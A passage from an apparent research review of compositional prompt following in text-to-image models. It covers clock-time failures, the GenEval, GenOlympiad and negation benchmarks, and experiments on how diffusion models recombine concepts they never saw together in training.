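Clocks are better evidence because anyone can check where the hands point. When Analytics India Magazine asked DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1 for a clock showing 6:30, the images showed 10:10. Advertisers favour that time because the hands frame the maker's logo and look a little like a smile.

In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 generators in October 2026 for pictures containing three clocks. When the prompt gave no time, 67 percent of pictures showed 10:10 on all three. Cazzaniga then asked 20 current generators for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. One prompt gave the times in digits, another described where each hand should point relative to the numerals, and a third added a simple drawing of the dials to that description.

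| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | – | 69% |
| Time in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hands described in words | 30% | 18% |
| Description plus a drawing | 75% | 2% |

Describing the position of the hands worked no better than the digits. The drawing helped a great deal, but it also made some clocks look flatter, and a plainer dial may be easier to draw. Two AI models read the clocks and agreed on 96 percent of them. No human has yet checked a sample of the readings they agreed on.

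The averages conceal very large differences between generators:

| Generator | Clocks at 10:10 with no time given (of 27) | Pictures correct with digits (of 9) | With a drawing (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 | 0 | 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 | 0 | 3 |

These results don't fully fit the explanation from typical photographs. Seedream 5 Pro nearly always draws 10:10 by default, yet it drew all the requested times correctly when the prompt gave them in digits. Ideogram 4.5 seldom draws 10:10 by default, but it got no picture right from digits. So how often a generator defaults to 10:10 doesn't determine whether it can draw a requested time. The explanation fits Flux.2 Max best, which drew every clock at 10:10 regardless of the prompt.

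In an earlier trial, the generator wrote the requested time as text on the dial in six pictures but left the hands at 10:10. Cazzaniga did not examine any training photographs, so their role in the error remains a plausible guess.

*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) supports the general finding with larger samples. It reports that 48 percent of 1,000 clocks from Flux.2 and 47 percent of 100 clocks from Google's Nano Banana showed 10:10, although the requested times varied.

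### Famous prompts and later training

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that the bet's publicly known examples are a poor test of general ability, because a company could train its model on pictures of exactly those scenes. Alexander had checked for this kind of problem in 2022, when he tried Marcus's old text prompts on GPT-3. He added a similar new example for each prompt, as he describes on Astral Codex Ten, and found no sign that OpenAI had patched the known ones by hand.

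The harder fox scene doesn't serve as the same kind of check for the bet, because it was both new and more crowded, and either could have caused GPT-4o's failure. A fair check would use new scenes of equal difficulty, such as an astronaut holding a badger that wears earrings.

Many generators still got the clocks wrong in October 2026, although the press had written about them by January 2025, so publicity alone evidently doesn't get a problem fixed. Davis's rabbit and violin tests are also too obscure to be likely targets for special training, although earlier versions had been online since 2022. Special training therefore probably doesn't account for most of the progress, but it could account for a model's success with any one famous picture.

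### What the solved scenes refute

The generator that drew all five scenes is part of a language model, and nobody had to solve artificial intelligence as a whole to build it. For scenes of this size, then, Vitor was wrong to call the problem AI-complete, and other commenters were wrong to expect that getting such prompts exactly right would take an entirely new paradigm beyond language models. Vitor could answer that the five prompts were a poor test of the problem he had in mind, which is close to Marcus's view.

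Alexander's own forecast did better, but the bet only partly confirmed it. He expected a system "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" to solve these problems. GPT-4o generates images differently from DALL-E 2, so its success doesn't show that size alone was enough. Imagen 3, which still uses diffusion, had reached the winning score six months earlier, but only by Alexander's unofficial count.

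The pictures also don't show how the later models succeed. GPT-4o may have learned a general way of putting lipstick on any animal, or its training data may have included enough animals in make-up that the fox was easy. OpenAI says only that it trained the model on online images and text together, then applied "aggressive post-training". Without access to the training data, nobody outside the company can tell how unusual a fox in lipstick was for the model.

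## Benchmarks of concept combinations in image models

Five prompts were enough to settle the 2022 bet, but a benchmark uses hundreds, so it can show how often a generator gets a combination of concepts right and which part it tends to get wrong.

### From a picture to a score

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is one of the most widely used of these tests. Its 553 prompts come from six templates: one object, two objects, two to four copies of an object, a coloured object, two objects in a stated position, and two objects in different colours. Software fills the templates at random from a list of 80 everyday objects.

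An image passes only if it meets every condition in its prompt. For "a photo of a red cup and a blue dog", it must show a cup and a dog, the cup must be red and the dog must be blue. An object detector, software that finds and outlines familiar kinds of object, checks for the cup and the dog. A second model then picks the colour that best fits each object, with the background greyed out. For other prompts, the software counts the outlines or compares the positions of their centres.

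GenEval's colour check can be wrong when the background shows through holes in an object, and its detector may merge overlapping objects of the same kind. But its verdicts matched human judgments for 83 percent of pictures, close to the 88 percent agreement between people. Many later benchmarks instead have a vision-language model answer a question about each claim, which allows a wider range of prompts.

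### The arithmetic of many claims

As with the harder fox scene, the chances of the separate claims multiply. For $n$ independent claims, each right with probability $q$,

$$P(\text{all correct}) = q^{\,n}$$

A generator that gets each claim right 95 percent of the time will get all of them right about 60 percent of the time for ten claims, and about 21 percent of the time for thirty. To get all ten right 95 percent of the time, it would need to be about 99.5 percent accurate on each.

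*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) provides data that can test this formula. Its 800 prompts each contain 3 to 10 "atoms" (objects, counts, attributes or relations), with 100 prompts for each number of atoms. People checked each atom separately for half of the pictures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 84.4 percent of atoms right, but it got every atom right in only 31.0 percent of prompts.

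If each atom independently had an 84.4 percent chance of being right, the average over prompts of these lengths would be about 36 percent. Multiplying the chances therefore accounts for most of the gap between 84 and 31 percent. Some of the remaining five points may come from differences between atoms. For example, Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99 percent of the time but got their relative positions right only 60 percent of the time. Squaring the average of those rates, 79.5 percent, gives a 63 percent chance of getting both right, while multiplying the rates themselves gives 59 percent.

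The longest prompts may be harder than the formula implies. The four newest models in the study averaged close to zero on prompts with the most atoms, although their overall rates would give about 9 percent for prompts with ten atoms. Models may handle each atom less reliably when a prompt contains many, as Scott Alexander suspected when GPT-4o failed at the harder fox scene.

### GenEval's rise and its drifting judge

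In 2023, the best generator that Ghosh and colleagues tested scored 0.61 on GenEval. The highest score by any model was only 15 percent on the position prompts and 35 percent on the prompts with two coloured objects. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that recent models score about 0.90. *RAISE* (2026) reports 0.94 for a system that, without extra training, checks its pictures against the prompt and revises them.

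Even these figures probably understate the progress. Kamath and colleagues had three people judge each picture from eight generators and compared the results with GenEval's own scores. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is older than the benchmark, scored 44.8 percent with GenEval's software and 42.5 percent with people. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 75.4 percent with the software and 93.1 percent with people. GenEval still used the same detector and colour model, which increasingly rejected correct pictures as the pictures changed, a problem Kamath and colleagues call benchmark drift. *EPIC* (2026) describes a similar check, in which GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 pictures that GenEval had failed and accepted 190 of them.

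With rewritten prompts, human judges accepted at least 94.8 percent of the pictures from each of the four newest generators, so GenEval can no longer separate them. Rewriting helped some models a great deal, raising FLUX.1-dev's human score from 73.1 to 95.3 percent, although GenEval's short prompts already state everything the test checks. FLUX.1-dev could evidently already draw most of these scenes but was less reliable with short prompts. Training on long captions, which also made DALL-E 3 depend on expanded prompts, may be the reason.

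*Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also describes basic prompt following as largely saturated. It tested 18 generators and found that the top scores were lowest for physical logic, anatomy, animals and contact between things, where no model reached 44 out of 100. The results for longer prompts show that the saturation applies only to prompts that make a few claims at a time.

### A benchmark of hard constraints

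Hu and colleagues set out to find where the best generators still fail. GenOlympiad, published in October 2026, has 801 prompts in nine groups:

- **Quantity and precision:** large numbers of objects, exact angles and instrument readings
- **Latent computation:** results that the prompt doesn't state, such as 23 dice whose faces add up to 131
- **Physical consistency:** gravity, optics and stress
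- **Spatial and 3D reasoning:** perspective, or a solid unfolded into a flat pattern
- **Text fidelity:** readable text that obeys a rule, such as twelve lines that all end in "-ation"
- **Symbolic systems:** circuits, sheet music and molecular diagrams
- **Long-range consistency:** a comic character who keeps the same hat and rings from panel to panel
- **Counterfactual instructions:** scenes that contradict common sense, such as a football team celebrating its last place
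- **World knowledge:** correct flags or the time difference between two countries

Each prompt has its own scoring program. The program starts with easy questions, such as whether there are many dice and whether their top faces are visible, and a picture that fails any of them scores zero. It then moves on to hard questions, an average of 2.2 per prompt, such as whether there are exactly 23 dice and whether they add up to 131. The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which the picture passes every question. The relaxed score gives partial credit.

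Vision-language models often miscount, so for most hard questions the judge first marks the evidence on the picture. For example, it draws a box around each die and checks the boxes, and then ordinary code counts them and adds the numbers. On 117 questions that needed such marks, the judge agreed with people 68.4 percent of the time without them and 91.5 percent with them. If the judge can't mark the evidence properly after several tries, the task is left out of the generator's score. This happened more often with weaker generators, so different generators' scores don't cover exactly the same tasks.

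| System | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by code | 40.5 | 56.1 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 | 14.9 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 3.5 | 10.3 |

These scores are weak evidence of how models handle ordinary requests, because Hu and colleagues tried candidate tasks on five models and dropped those that the models handled well. Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-2.5 were not among the five, which gives them some advantage over the models that were.

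The difficulty also differs from that of GenEval 2. Tasks have only 2.2 hard questions on average, so Nano Banana Pro's strict score of 23.9 means it passes each one roughly 50 percent of the time, or somewhat more often if easy questions cause some of the zeros. It therefore fails mostly because individual requirements are hard, and less because there are many of them.

GPT-6 Astra, a language model, made its pictures for the test by writing web pages whose code draws them. A program can place exactly 23 dice by repeating an instruction 23 times, and it can compute an angle instead of estimating it. GPT-6 Astra's pictures were less attractive, averaging 4.61 on a ten-point scale of visual appeal, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5's. GPT-6 Astra also had internet access, which could have helped with questions about the world.

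### Working out the picture and drawing it

An image generator can fail to draw 23 dice that add up to 131 because it can't find numbers with that sum, or because it can't draw the dice even with the right numbers. Rewriting the prompt helps to distinguish these causes. A language model could replace the sum with sixteen sixes and seven fives, so that the generator only has to draw them.

Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, rewrite all the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol draw the pictures itself by writing code, and they ran GPT-Image-2.5 a second time on the original prompts to see how much its scores varied by chance. The table gives the strict scores.

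| Group | Original prompts, two runs | Rewritten prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent computation | 6.5 and 10.4 | 55.8 | 53.3 |
| Text fidelity | 30.4 and 25.6 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| Long-range consistency | 9.8 and 9.9 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Physical consistency | 8.1 and 10.8 | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2 and 12.7 | 24.3 | 31.6 |
| World knowledge | 6.8 and 11.5 | 17.8 | 26.0 |
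| Counterfactual instructions | 23.0 and 18.4 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Symbolic systems | 20.5 and 13.5 | 30.4 | 42.3 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4 and 16.5 | 12.5 | 28.2 |
| All tasks | 14.9 and 14.2 | 33.0 | 37.5 |

The overall score more than doubled with no change to the image generator. The latent computation score rose most, by 49 points. GPT-Image-2.5 could therefore draw many of the pictures it had missed once another model had worked out what they should contain. On those tasks, the rewritten prompts did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol's own code.

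Spatial reasoning is the exception, with its score falling from 18.4 to 12.5. But each group has fewer than a hundred tasks, so a six-point change could easily be chance, and the relaxed score hardly moved (34.6 to 34.3). It is safer to conclude only that rewriting didn't help. GPT-5.6 Sol could work out some of the layouts, since its code scored 28.2 on the same group. Either its descriptions didn't convey the geometry, or GPT-Image-2.5 couldn't follow them. A sentence about perspective leaves the generator to work out much of the geometry that code can specify with coordinates.

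Rewriting prompts with PromptEnhancer-32B, a smaller model built to improve image prompts, left the overall strict score almost unchanged at 15.1. The gain from rewriting seems to depend on how well the rewriter can solve the problem implicit in the prompt.

*T2I-ReasonBench* (2025) reports the same two obstacles across 16 generators. Many of the generators misunderstood prompts with an implied meaning, such as idioms. Even when the part of the system that reads the text could reason correctly, the picture often didn't reflect the result. A more direct test than either study's would check first whether each rewritten prompt contains the right solution, then whether the picture matches it.

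### Complex descriptions of real photographs

In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) tested four commercial generators in August 2026 on descriptions that people had written for real photographs. A language model rated about 7,000 descriptions for difficulty, and the researchers used 48 with the highest rating.

For each picture, GPT-5.4-Pro wrote a list of weighted requirements and possible errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro decided which applied. The score is

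$$\text{score} = \max\!\left(0,\; 100 \times \frac{\text{weight of requirements met} - \text{weight of errors}}{\text{weight of all requirements}}\right)$$

Gemini 3 Pro Image (also called Nano Banana Pro) scored 84.8, FLUX.2 82.3, Ideogram 3.0 65.7 and Hunyuan 3.0 63.3. The top two missed an average of half a requirement per picture. They most often got the number of objects wrong, while the other two more often garbled text or, in Ideogram's case, left something out.

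One description has four boys on starting blocks numbered 5 to 8 at an indoor pool. FLUX.2 was the only generator to number the blocks correctly. Hunyuan drew three swimmers, garbled the numbers and put splashes in the water before anyone had dived in. It still got credit for the pool, the officials, the spectators behind a yellow railing and the eye-level view, and scored 13.7 after deductions.

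Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 on this test and 23.9 on GenOlympiad. The scores are compatible because this test gives partial credit and doesn't favor prompts that generators fail. The order of the top two generators is uncertain because they are only 2.5 points apart, each had one try per prompt, and the judge comes from the same family as the winner. Nobody checked the judge's verdicts against human ones. When the prompt asked for a mailbox with a written address, the judge gave FLUX.2 full credit for the exact address but also deducted points for garbled letters in it.

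### Does scaling leave a flaw in place?

*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026), a survey first released in November 2025, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion than the rise in GenEval scores suggests. It argues that negation, counting and spatial relations expose a "fundamental flaw" in current image generators that making them larger cannot fix. It gives three reasons: captions seldom mention what is absent (about 0.4 to 2.5 percent do so explicitly in four common datasets), networks that work with continuous quantities are unsuited to discrete logic, and evaluations reward pictures that look plausible.

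They also argue that these abilities interfere with one another. They measure this by dividing the actual success rate on combined prompts by the rate that independence would give:

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{all correct})}{P(\text{count})\,P(\text{position})\,P(\text{negation})}$$

In their hypothetical example, a generator that gets each of three parts right 70 percent of the time should get all three right 34 percent of the time, but interference with $\rho$ of about 0.58 reduces this to 20 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on GenEval 2, a similar ratio is about 0.87 (31 percent against the predicted 36), and part of that shortfall may come from unequal atoms. The shortfall is much smaller than in the example, though GenEval 2 has no negation.

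Later scores contradict the idea that image models have a fixed limit on simple counting and positions. With rewritten prompts, people accepted 96.7 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's GenEval pictures. Even if every failure had been in the position group, the model would have got about 80 percent of that group right, compared with at most 15 percent for any model in the 2023 test. By the same reasoning, it got at least three quarters of the pictures right when counting up to four objects. Larger numbers and more complex layouts are still hard, as GenOlympiad shows.

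*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested how eleven open models handle negation, using 4,800 prompts that matched positive requests such as "a red cup" with negative ones such as "a non-red cup". The object had to appear in both cases, so a model couldn't pass by leaving out the cup. Nine of the eleven models did worse on a single negative statement than on a single positive one. Across all the models, success with colours fell from 85.0 percent on positive statements to 31.3 percent on negative ones. In 41.5 percent of all failed statements, the picture showed exactly what the prompt ruled out.

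| Model | One positive statement | One negative statement | Two of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% | 0.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% | 4.8% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 66.2% | 44.7% | 8.4% |
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% | 6.4% |

Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of these models, did better than FLUX.2-klein on a negative statement, though it probably doesn't understand "non-red" any better. A cup can be many colours other than red, so a generator that responds weakly to the word "red" will often pass by chance, while one that responds strongly to "red" but ignores "non" will fail. Better training on the things captions mention could therefore make a model worse at negation.

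Scores for two statements of each kind are low in large part because a model must get every statement right, so the success rates multiply. For HunyuanImage-2.1, the rates for single statements multiply to 8.8 percent, close to the actual 8.4. For FLUX.2-dev, they multiply to 10.6 percent, well above the actual 6.4, so interference between statements may vary by model. Some of the difference may also come from the extra objects that longer relation prompts add.

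Elfatairy and colleagues didn't test commercial systems or prompts rewritten by a language model. If a language model changed "a non-red cup" to "a blue cup", the user could get a suitable image even if the generator hadn't learned what "non" means.

As with the bet, this progress doesn't show that scale alone is enough. GPT-6 Astra's result supports one of the survey's recommendations, adding explicit symbolic methods, since a computer program is such a method. But a language model wrote the program, so a neural network can evidently handle a good deal of discrete logic when it has a suitable way to express the result. The survey relied mostly on older image models, and its claim of a fundamental flaw is too strong for counting and simple positions.

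### What the judge can miss

Checking claims one at a time can miss cases where a generator draws a figure of speech literally, a problem that *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) examines. If a prompt calls a lawyer a shark, a picture containing a real shark passes the question "Is there a shark?" On 40 prompts with figures of speech, GPT-Image-2 scored 98.5 out of 100 on questions of this kind, but 76.25 on a measure designed to catch literal drawings.

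Elfatairy and colleagues also tested how the wording of a question affects vision-language judges. They compared eight judges with people, asking either "Is the bench wooden?" or "Is the bench non-wooden?" All eight agreed less with people when the question was negated, by up to 18.8 points on a 100-point scale that corrects for chance. A judge with the same weakness as the generator could make the generator seem better or worse at negation than it is, which is why Elfatairy and colleagues use detectors and measurements for their own scoring.

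### Harder prompts and rarer prompts

A prompt can be hard because it asks for a lot or because it asks for something unusual. The swimming competition is an ordinary scene with many exact details. "A green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo", one of Kamath and colleagues' examples, has only five atoms, but few photographs show such a scene. The 23 dice are familiar objects, but the sum is hard.

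GenEval 2 doesn't separate these two kinds of difficulty. It mostly combines objects, attributes and relations at random, so each added atom makes the prompt longer and the combination rarer, and either could explain the decline from three atoms to ten. Results on GenEval's random pairs of objects are some evidence that current generators can handle unusual pairings, but Ghosh and colleagues chose the pairs without counting how often the objects appear together in training captions.

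GPT-Image-2.5 scored 23.0 and 18.4 in its two runs on GenOlympiad's counterfactual group, somewhat above its overall averages of 14.9 and 14.2. This suggests that rare combinations contradicting common sense were not its biggest problem, but the filter kept only difficult tasks in every group, so comparisons between groups are unreliable.

A cleaner experiment would keep the number and kind of claims the same and change only how familiar the combination is. For example, it could replace a woman in lipstick with a fox in lipstick and leave the astronaut and the pose unchanged.

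## Experiments that control or count the training data

A generator's picture of a fox in lipstick shows that it can recombine concepts, but only if its training data contained no such pictures. To check this, researchers can train a small model on pictures they made themselves, leaving out chosen combinations, or they can search a public training set and count how often a combination occurs.

### Three meanings of interpolation

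The common criticism that generators only interpolate between their training examples can mean at least three things. A model might blend stored pictures, so that a red triangle and a blue circle average to a purplish smear with two outlines. It might fill a gap between values it has seen, for example by drawing a circle with a radius of 12.5 pixels after training on radii of 12 and 13. Or it might recombine factors it learned from different pictures, for example by drawing a blue triangle after seeing only red triangles and blue circles.

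Blending and gap filling are interpolation in the ordinary mathematical sense. Whether recombination also counts as interpolation depends on how one defines "between", as a very small training set can show.

### Four familiar combinations and four new ones

Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, trained generators on pictures of a single object that was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The training data covered four of the eight possible combinations, with 1,500 pictures of each.

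| | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Large red | In training | In training |
| Small red | In training | New, one change |
| Large blue | In training | New, one change |
| Small blue | New, one change | New, two changes |

A combination's distance from the training data is the number of attributes that must change to match the nearest combination in training. A small blue triangle is at distance two, since the only triangles in training were large and red.

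Each combination can be written as three digits, with 0 for circle, red and large, and 1 for triangle, blue and small. The digits of the four training combinations add up to 0 or 1, so the digits of any weighted average of them add up to at most 1. The digits of the new combinations add up to 2 or 3, so none of these combinations lies between the old ones in the narrow sense of being a weighted average of them. They all do in a wider sense, because the model has seen the value of each digit separately. Calling a correct small blue triangle "interpolation" uses the wider sense, which includes much of what people usually mean by combining concepts.

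A diffusion model handled this grid almost perfectly when its training labels explicitly gave shape, colour and size. Farid and colleagues then replaced the labels with CLIP-encoded text, and in a further version left some of these properties out of the training text. Test requests always named all three. Separate classifiers judged the pictures, and a picture counted as correct only if all three properties were right.

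| Labels in training | Combinations in training | New, one change | New, two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit properties | 97.3% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Complete text | 74.2% | 71.4% | 48.4% |
| Text with omissions | 76.6% | 62.5% | 1.6% |

Text made the model worse even at combinations it had seen, so novelty doesn't explain all of the decline. The omissions left the model about as good as before at familiar combinations but nearly eliminated its success with the small blue triangle.

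A generator that drew one of the eight combinations at random would be right 12.5 percent of the time, so a model that scored 1.6 percent was reliably drawing something else. In a related test with explicit properties, Farid and colleagues hid each property from the training labels with a probability of 10 percent and looked at what the model drew. Asked for a large blue triangle, it tended to draw a large red one. Asked for a small red triangle, it sometimes drew a small red circle or a large red triangle. These are realistic pictures of the nearest combinations in training. Even with properties hidden, 73 percent of the labels were complete ($0.9^3$), which is probably a far higher share than among the captions people write for photographs.

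The form of the model's output also mattered. The diffusion model predicts continuous values, while MaskGIT, another kind of generator, picks each piece of a picture from a fixed list of codes. With explicit labels, MaskGIT drew familiar combinations correctly 85.6 percent of the time but small blue triangles only 0.7 percent of the time. Farid and colleagues changed one component at a time to find the cause, and the big improvement came from replacing the list of codes with continuous values. Models that build a picture in sequence showed the same gap, drawing small blue triangles correctly 6.2 percent of the time with codes and 46.9 percent of the time with continuous values.

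Farid and colleagues also gave MaskGIT an additional continuous training goal, which helped in part. When they switched off the neurons most involved in colour in this modified model, accuracy fell by 38 percentage points on combinations that differed in colour but by only 5 on those that differed in shape. In the ordinary MaskGIT, the drops were similar (18 and 15 points). This is some of the most direct evidence that the modified model recombines concepts, since it seems to keep colour and shape partly separate. They can only guess why continuous outputs encourage this.

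### Variety, quantity and range

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how many combinations a model needs to see, which a grid of eight can't show. It used four shapes and eight colours, and kept the total number of training pictures fixed while changing how many of the 32 combinations they covered. Covering more combinations raised accuracy on the unseen ones, even though each covered combination then had fewer pictures. Adding pictures of the same combinations gave no consistent gain. With 10,000 pictures spread over three quarters of the grid, each covered combination had about 417, and the model drew every missing combination correctly.

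In a variation with different numbers of shapes and colours, accuracy depended on how many colours each shape had appeared in. With two colours per shape, the models got about 40 percent of new combinations right. With four, they got between 59 and 100 percent, and with six or more they made no mistakes.

That requirement is stricter than in the smaller grid, where the diffusion model recombined triangles after seeing them in only one colour and size. The labels may explain the difference. Farid and colleagues mostly used exact hues and sizes, while Sethi and colleagues used unrelated categories for colours and shapes, so their labels didn't show which colours were similar. Farid and colleagues also found that recombination became less stable when they replaced exact values with two-way categories.

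Training on more combinations also helped with most other pairs of properties. For position and size, accuracy on size rose from 46.3 percent with a quarter of the combinations in training to 99.7 percent with three quarters. The exception was shape and number of objects, where only 10.0 percent of shapes were correct even at the highest coverage. In most of those pictures, the scoring software merged touching objects into one, so the low figure is partly due to the scoring.

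All of these new combinations used values within the training range. Sethi and colleagues tested single properties at values in gaps within that range and beyond its edges.

| Property | Values in training | Unseen values inside the range | Values outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 5 to 20 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | Within 18 pixels of the centre, each way | 97.4% | 29.7% |
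| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 100% | 68.0% |
| Number of objects | 2 to 7 | – | 52.5% |

The models filled gaps in the training range almost without error but extrapolated only slightly beyond it. Models from every training run could draw a circle of radius 24, but none could draw one of radius 27. Training on eight times as many pictures did not change this. For rotation and number, results varied widely around the average between runs that began from different random weights. Four of ten runs handled every angle outside the range, while three failed completely near 0°, the angle farthest from training.

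An out-of-range value for one property could also reduce accuracy on another. In a model trained on size, position, shape and colour together, an out-of-range position cut accuracy on ordinary shapes from 100 to 32 percent but left colour accuracy at 100 percent. An out-of-range size did not reduce accuracy on the other three properties. A model can therefore handle some properties independently but not others, so success at recombining one pair is weak evidence that it can recombine another.

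### Capabilities that a plain prompt does not reach

These experiments test finished models, whereas Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, followed models through training to see when they become able to recombine concepts. Three of them had introduced the grid of shapes, colours and sizes a year earlier, in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa and colleagues, 2023). That paper's title refers to the idea that the success rate on a combination behaves like the product of the success rates on its parts. Steady progress on the parts can therefore look like a sudden jump on the whole. If the success rate on each of three properties rises from 50 to 90 percent, the rate on all three together rises from 12.5 to 73 percent.

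Park and colleagues describe training as a path through a "concept space", in which each axis is one property. In the main experiment, the axes were colour and size. They trained the model on large red, large blue and small red circles. At regular points in training, they asked it for a small blue circle, the combination left out of the training data, then measured the colour and size of the output and plotted the result in the concept space.

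They also varied how strongly each property shows in the picture. If $G$ turns a list of properties $z$ into a picture, the "concept signal" of property $i$ is

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

which is how much the picture changes when that property changes slightly. A bright red and a bright blue give colour a strong signal, and two similar purples give it a weak one. Models learned a property faster when its signal was stronger.

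Early in training, the model's pictures of the small blue circle moved toward a similar shape from the training data, either a small red circle if size had the stronger signal or a large blue one if colour did. They then turned sharply toward the correct shape. A model whose training stopped before that turn would seem able only to repeat what it had seen.

Around the turn, the researchers also tried to produce the requested image in two other ways. They exaggerated the colour in the request, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7), or they added the component for "blue" directly to the model's internal representation of the request. Both methods worked consistently after about 6,000 training steps. The plain request succeeded only after about 8,000 steps in some of the five runs, and had not succeeded by the end of training in others.

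By the turn in training, the model could already draw the small blue circle, and later training mostly connected the request to that ability. One could object that the experimenter supplies the ability by pushing the request this hard, but the same pushes did nothing before the turn, which counts against that. The researchers also took the component that reads the request from a fully trained model and put it into earlier versions of the same model. Those versions began to produce the circle at about the point where the pushes began to work.

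The result was similar with CelebA, a collection of face photographs. A model trained without pictures of women in hats never produced one from a plain request in two million training steps. But from about 500,000 steps on, Park and colleagues could get such pictures by changing the model's internal representation.

Park and colleagues then made the training labels incomplete on purpose. They trained the model on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, hid the word "red" in some of the red-triangle labels, and tested the model on "blue triangle". As they hid the word in more labels, the model's output went from blue through purple to red. Every triangle in training was red, so a label that mentions only the triangle teaches the model that redness is part of what "triangle" means. They suggest that real captions have the same effect for strawberries, and show a then-current generator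 drawing a red one for "yellow strawberry".

They summarise the effect with a simple energy function, where $z_1$ runs from red (0) to blue (1), $z_2$ from circle to triangle, and $\alpha$ is the percentage of labels with the word hidden:

$$L(z_1, z_2) = \big((1 - s\alpha) - z_1\big)^2 + (1 - z_2)^2$$

Training moves toward the lowest point, at $z_1 = 1 - s\alpha$. With $s = 0.01$, the value they used, hiding half the labels puts the target halfway between red and blue. The formula reproduces the purple triangles but doesn't explain them, because it assumes that the target shifts in proportion to the missing labels.

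With half of the labels incomplete, exaggerating the colour still produced blue triangles in every run after about 1,000 steps, but the plain request failed in three of five runs even after 2,000. Incomplete labels had therefore harmed the model's response to the plain request more than its ability to draw blue triangles. Park and colleagues hypothesise that generative models in general have such hidden capabilities, though their evidence comes mostly from coloured shapes.

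### How a model can draw what it never saw

It is not obvious why a diffusion model produces anything new at all. Suppose its only task were to remove noise as accurately as possible from a fixed set of training pictures $x_1, \dots, x_N$. Given a noisy picture $y$ with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the best possible guess at the clean picture is a weighted average:

$$\hat{x}(y) = \sum_i w_i\, x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert y - x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

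When the noise is strong, many training pictures share the weight and the guess is blurry. As the noise shrinks, nearly all the weight goes to the closest picture. If two training pictures lie at squared distances of 4 and 6 from $y$, the closer one has about 1.3 times the weight of the other when $\sigma$ is 2, and about 70 billion times when $\sigma$ is 0.2. A perfect denoiser would therefore end at a copy of a training picture. Real networks must produce new pictures because they are imperfect denoisers in some way.

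*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) traces the shortfall to two properties of convolutional networks. The network computes each part of a picture from a small neighbourhood around it, and it applies the same rule everywhere. It therefore can't identify which training picture the whole image is closest to. Each patch moves toward whichever training patch it resembles, from any picture and any location, producing a mosaic. Ten training pictures divided into four regions would allow 10,000 mosaics if the regions were independent. The real number is smaller because neighbouring patches have to fit together, but it still grows exponentially with the number of patches.

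The theory predicts the specific pictures a network will generate. For convolutional networks trained on four standard collections of small images, the median $r^2$ between the predicted and generated pictures was 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. For networks with attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence one another, the figure was about 0.77 on one of these collections. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that attention helps make the mosaics coherent. Modern text-to-image generators rely heavily on attention, so the theory probably describes them even less well, and it doesn't cover text prompts.

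Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, extends the idea to models that follow instructions. In the test case, a model learns to place one to three objects at given locations and then has to place more. Bradley proves that correct composition, in a precisely defined sense, is equivalent to a kind of locality at every noise level, in which each part of the picture depends on only a few nearby pixels and a few parts of the instruction. If the instruction for the fourth object affects only the area around it, placing four objects is in principle no different from placing three. The theorem identifies the property a model needs but doesn't show whether training produces it. The test case also gives the model each object's location, which a prompt such as "a horse riding an astronaut" doesn't.

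Relations are the subject of Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning by Analogy*. Their example is a peacock eating rice. Someone who has never seen this can picture it from a chicken eating rice, because both birds have beaks and the beak does the eating. Their theorem covers a hierarchy of hidden features, in which general ones such as "peacock" determine more specific ones such as "beak". A new combination $d$ is within reach if, for every hidden feature $z$, some combination $\tilde d$ in training satisfies

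$$\operatorname{supp}\big(\mathrm{Pa}(z) \mid d\big) \subseteq \operatorname{supp}\big(\mathrm{Pa}(z) \mid \tilde d\,\big)$$

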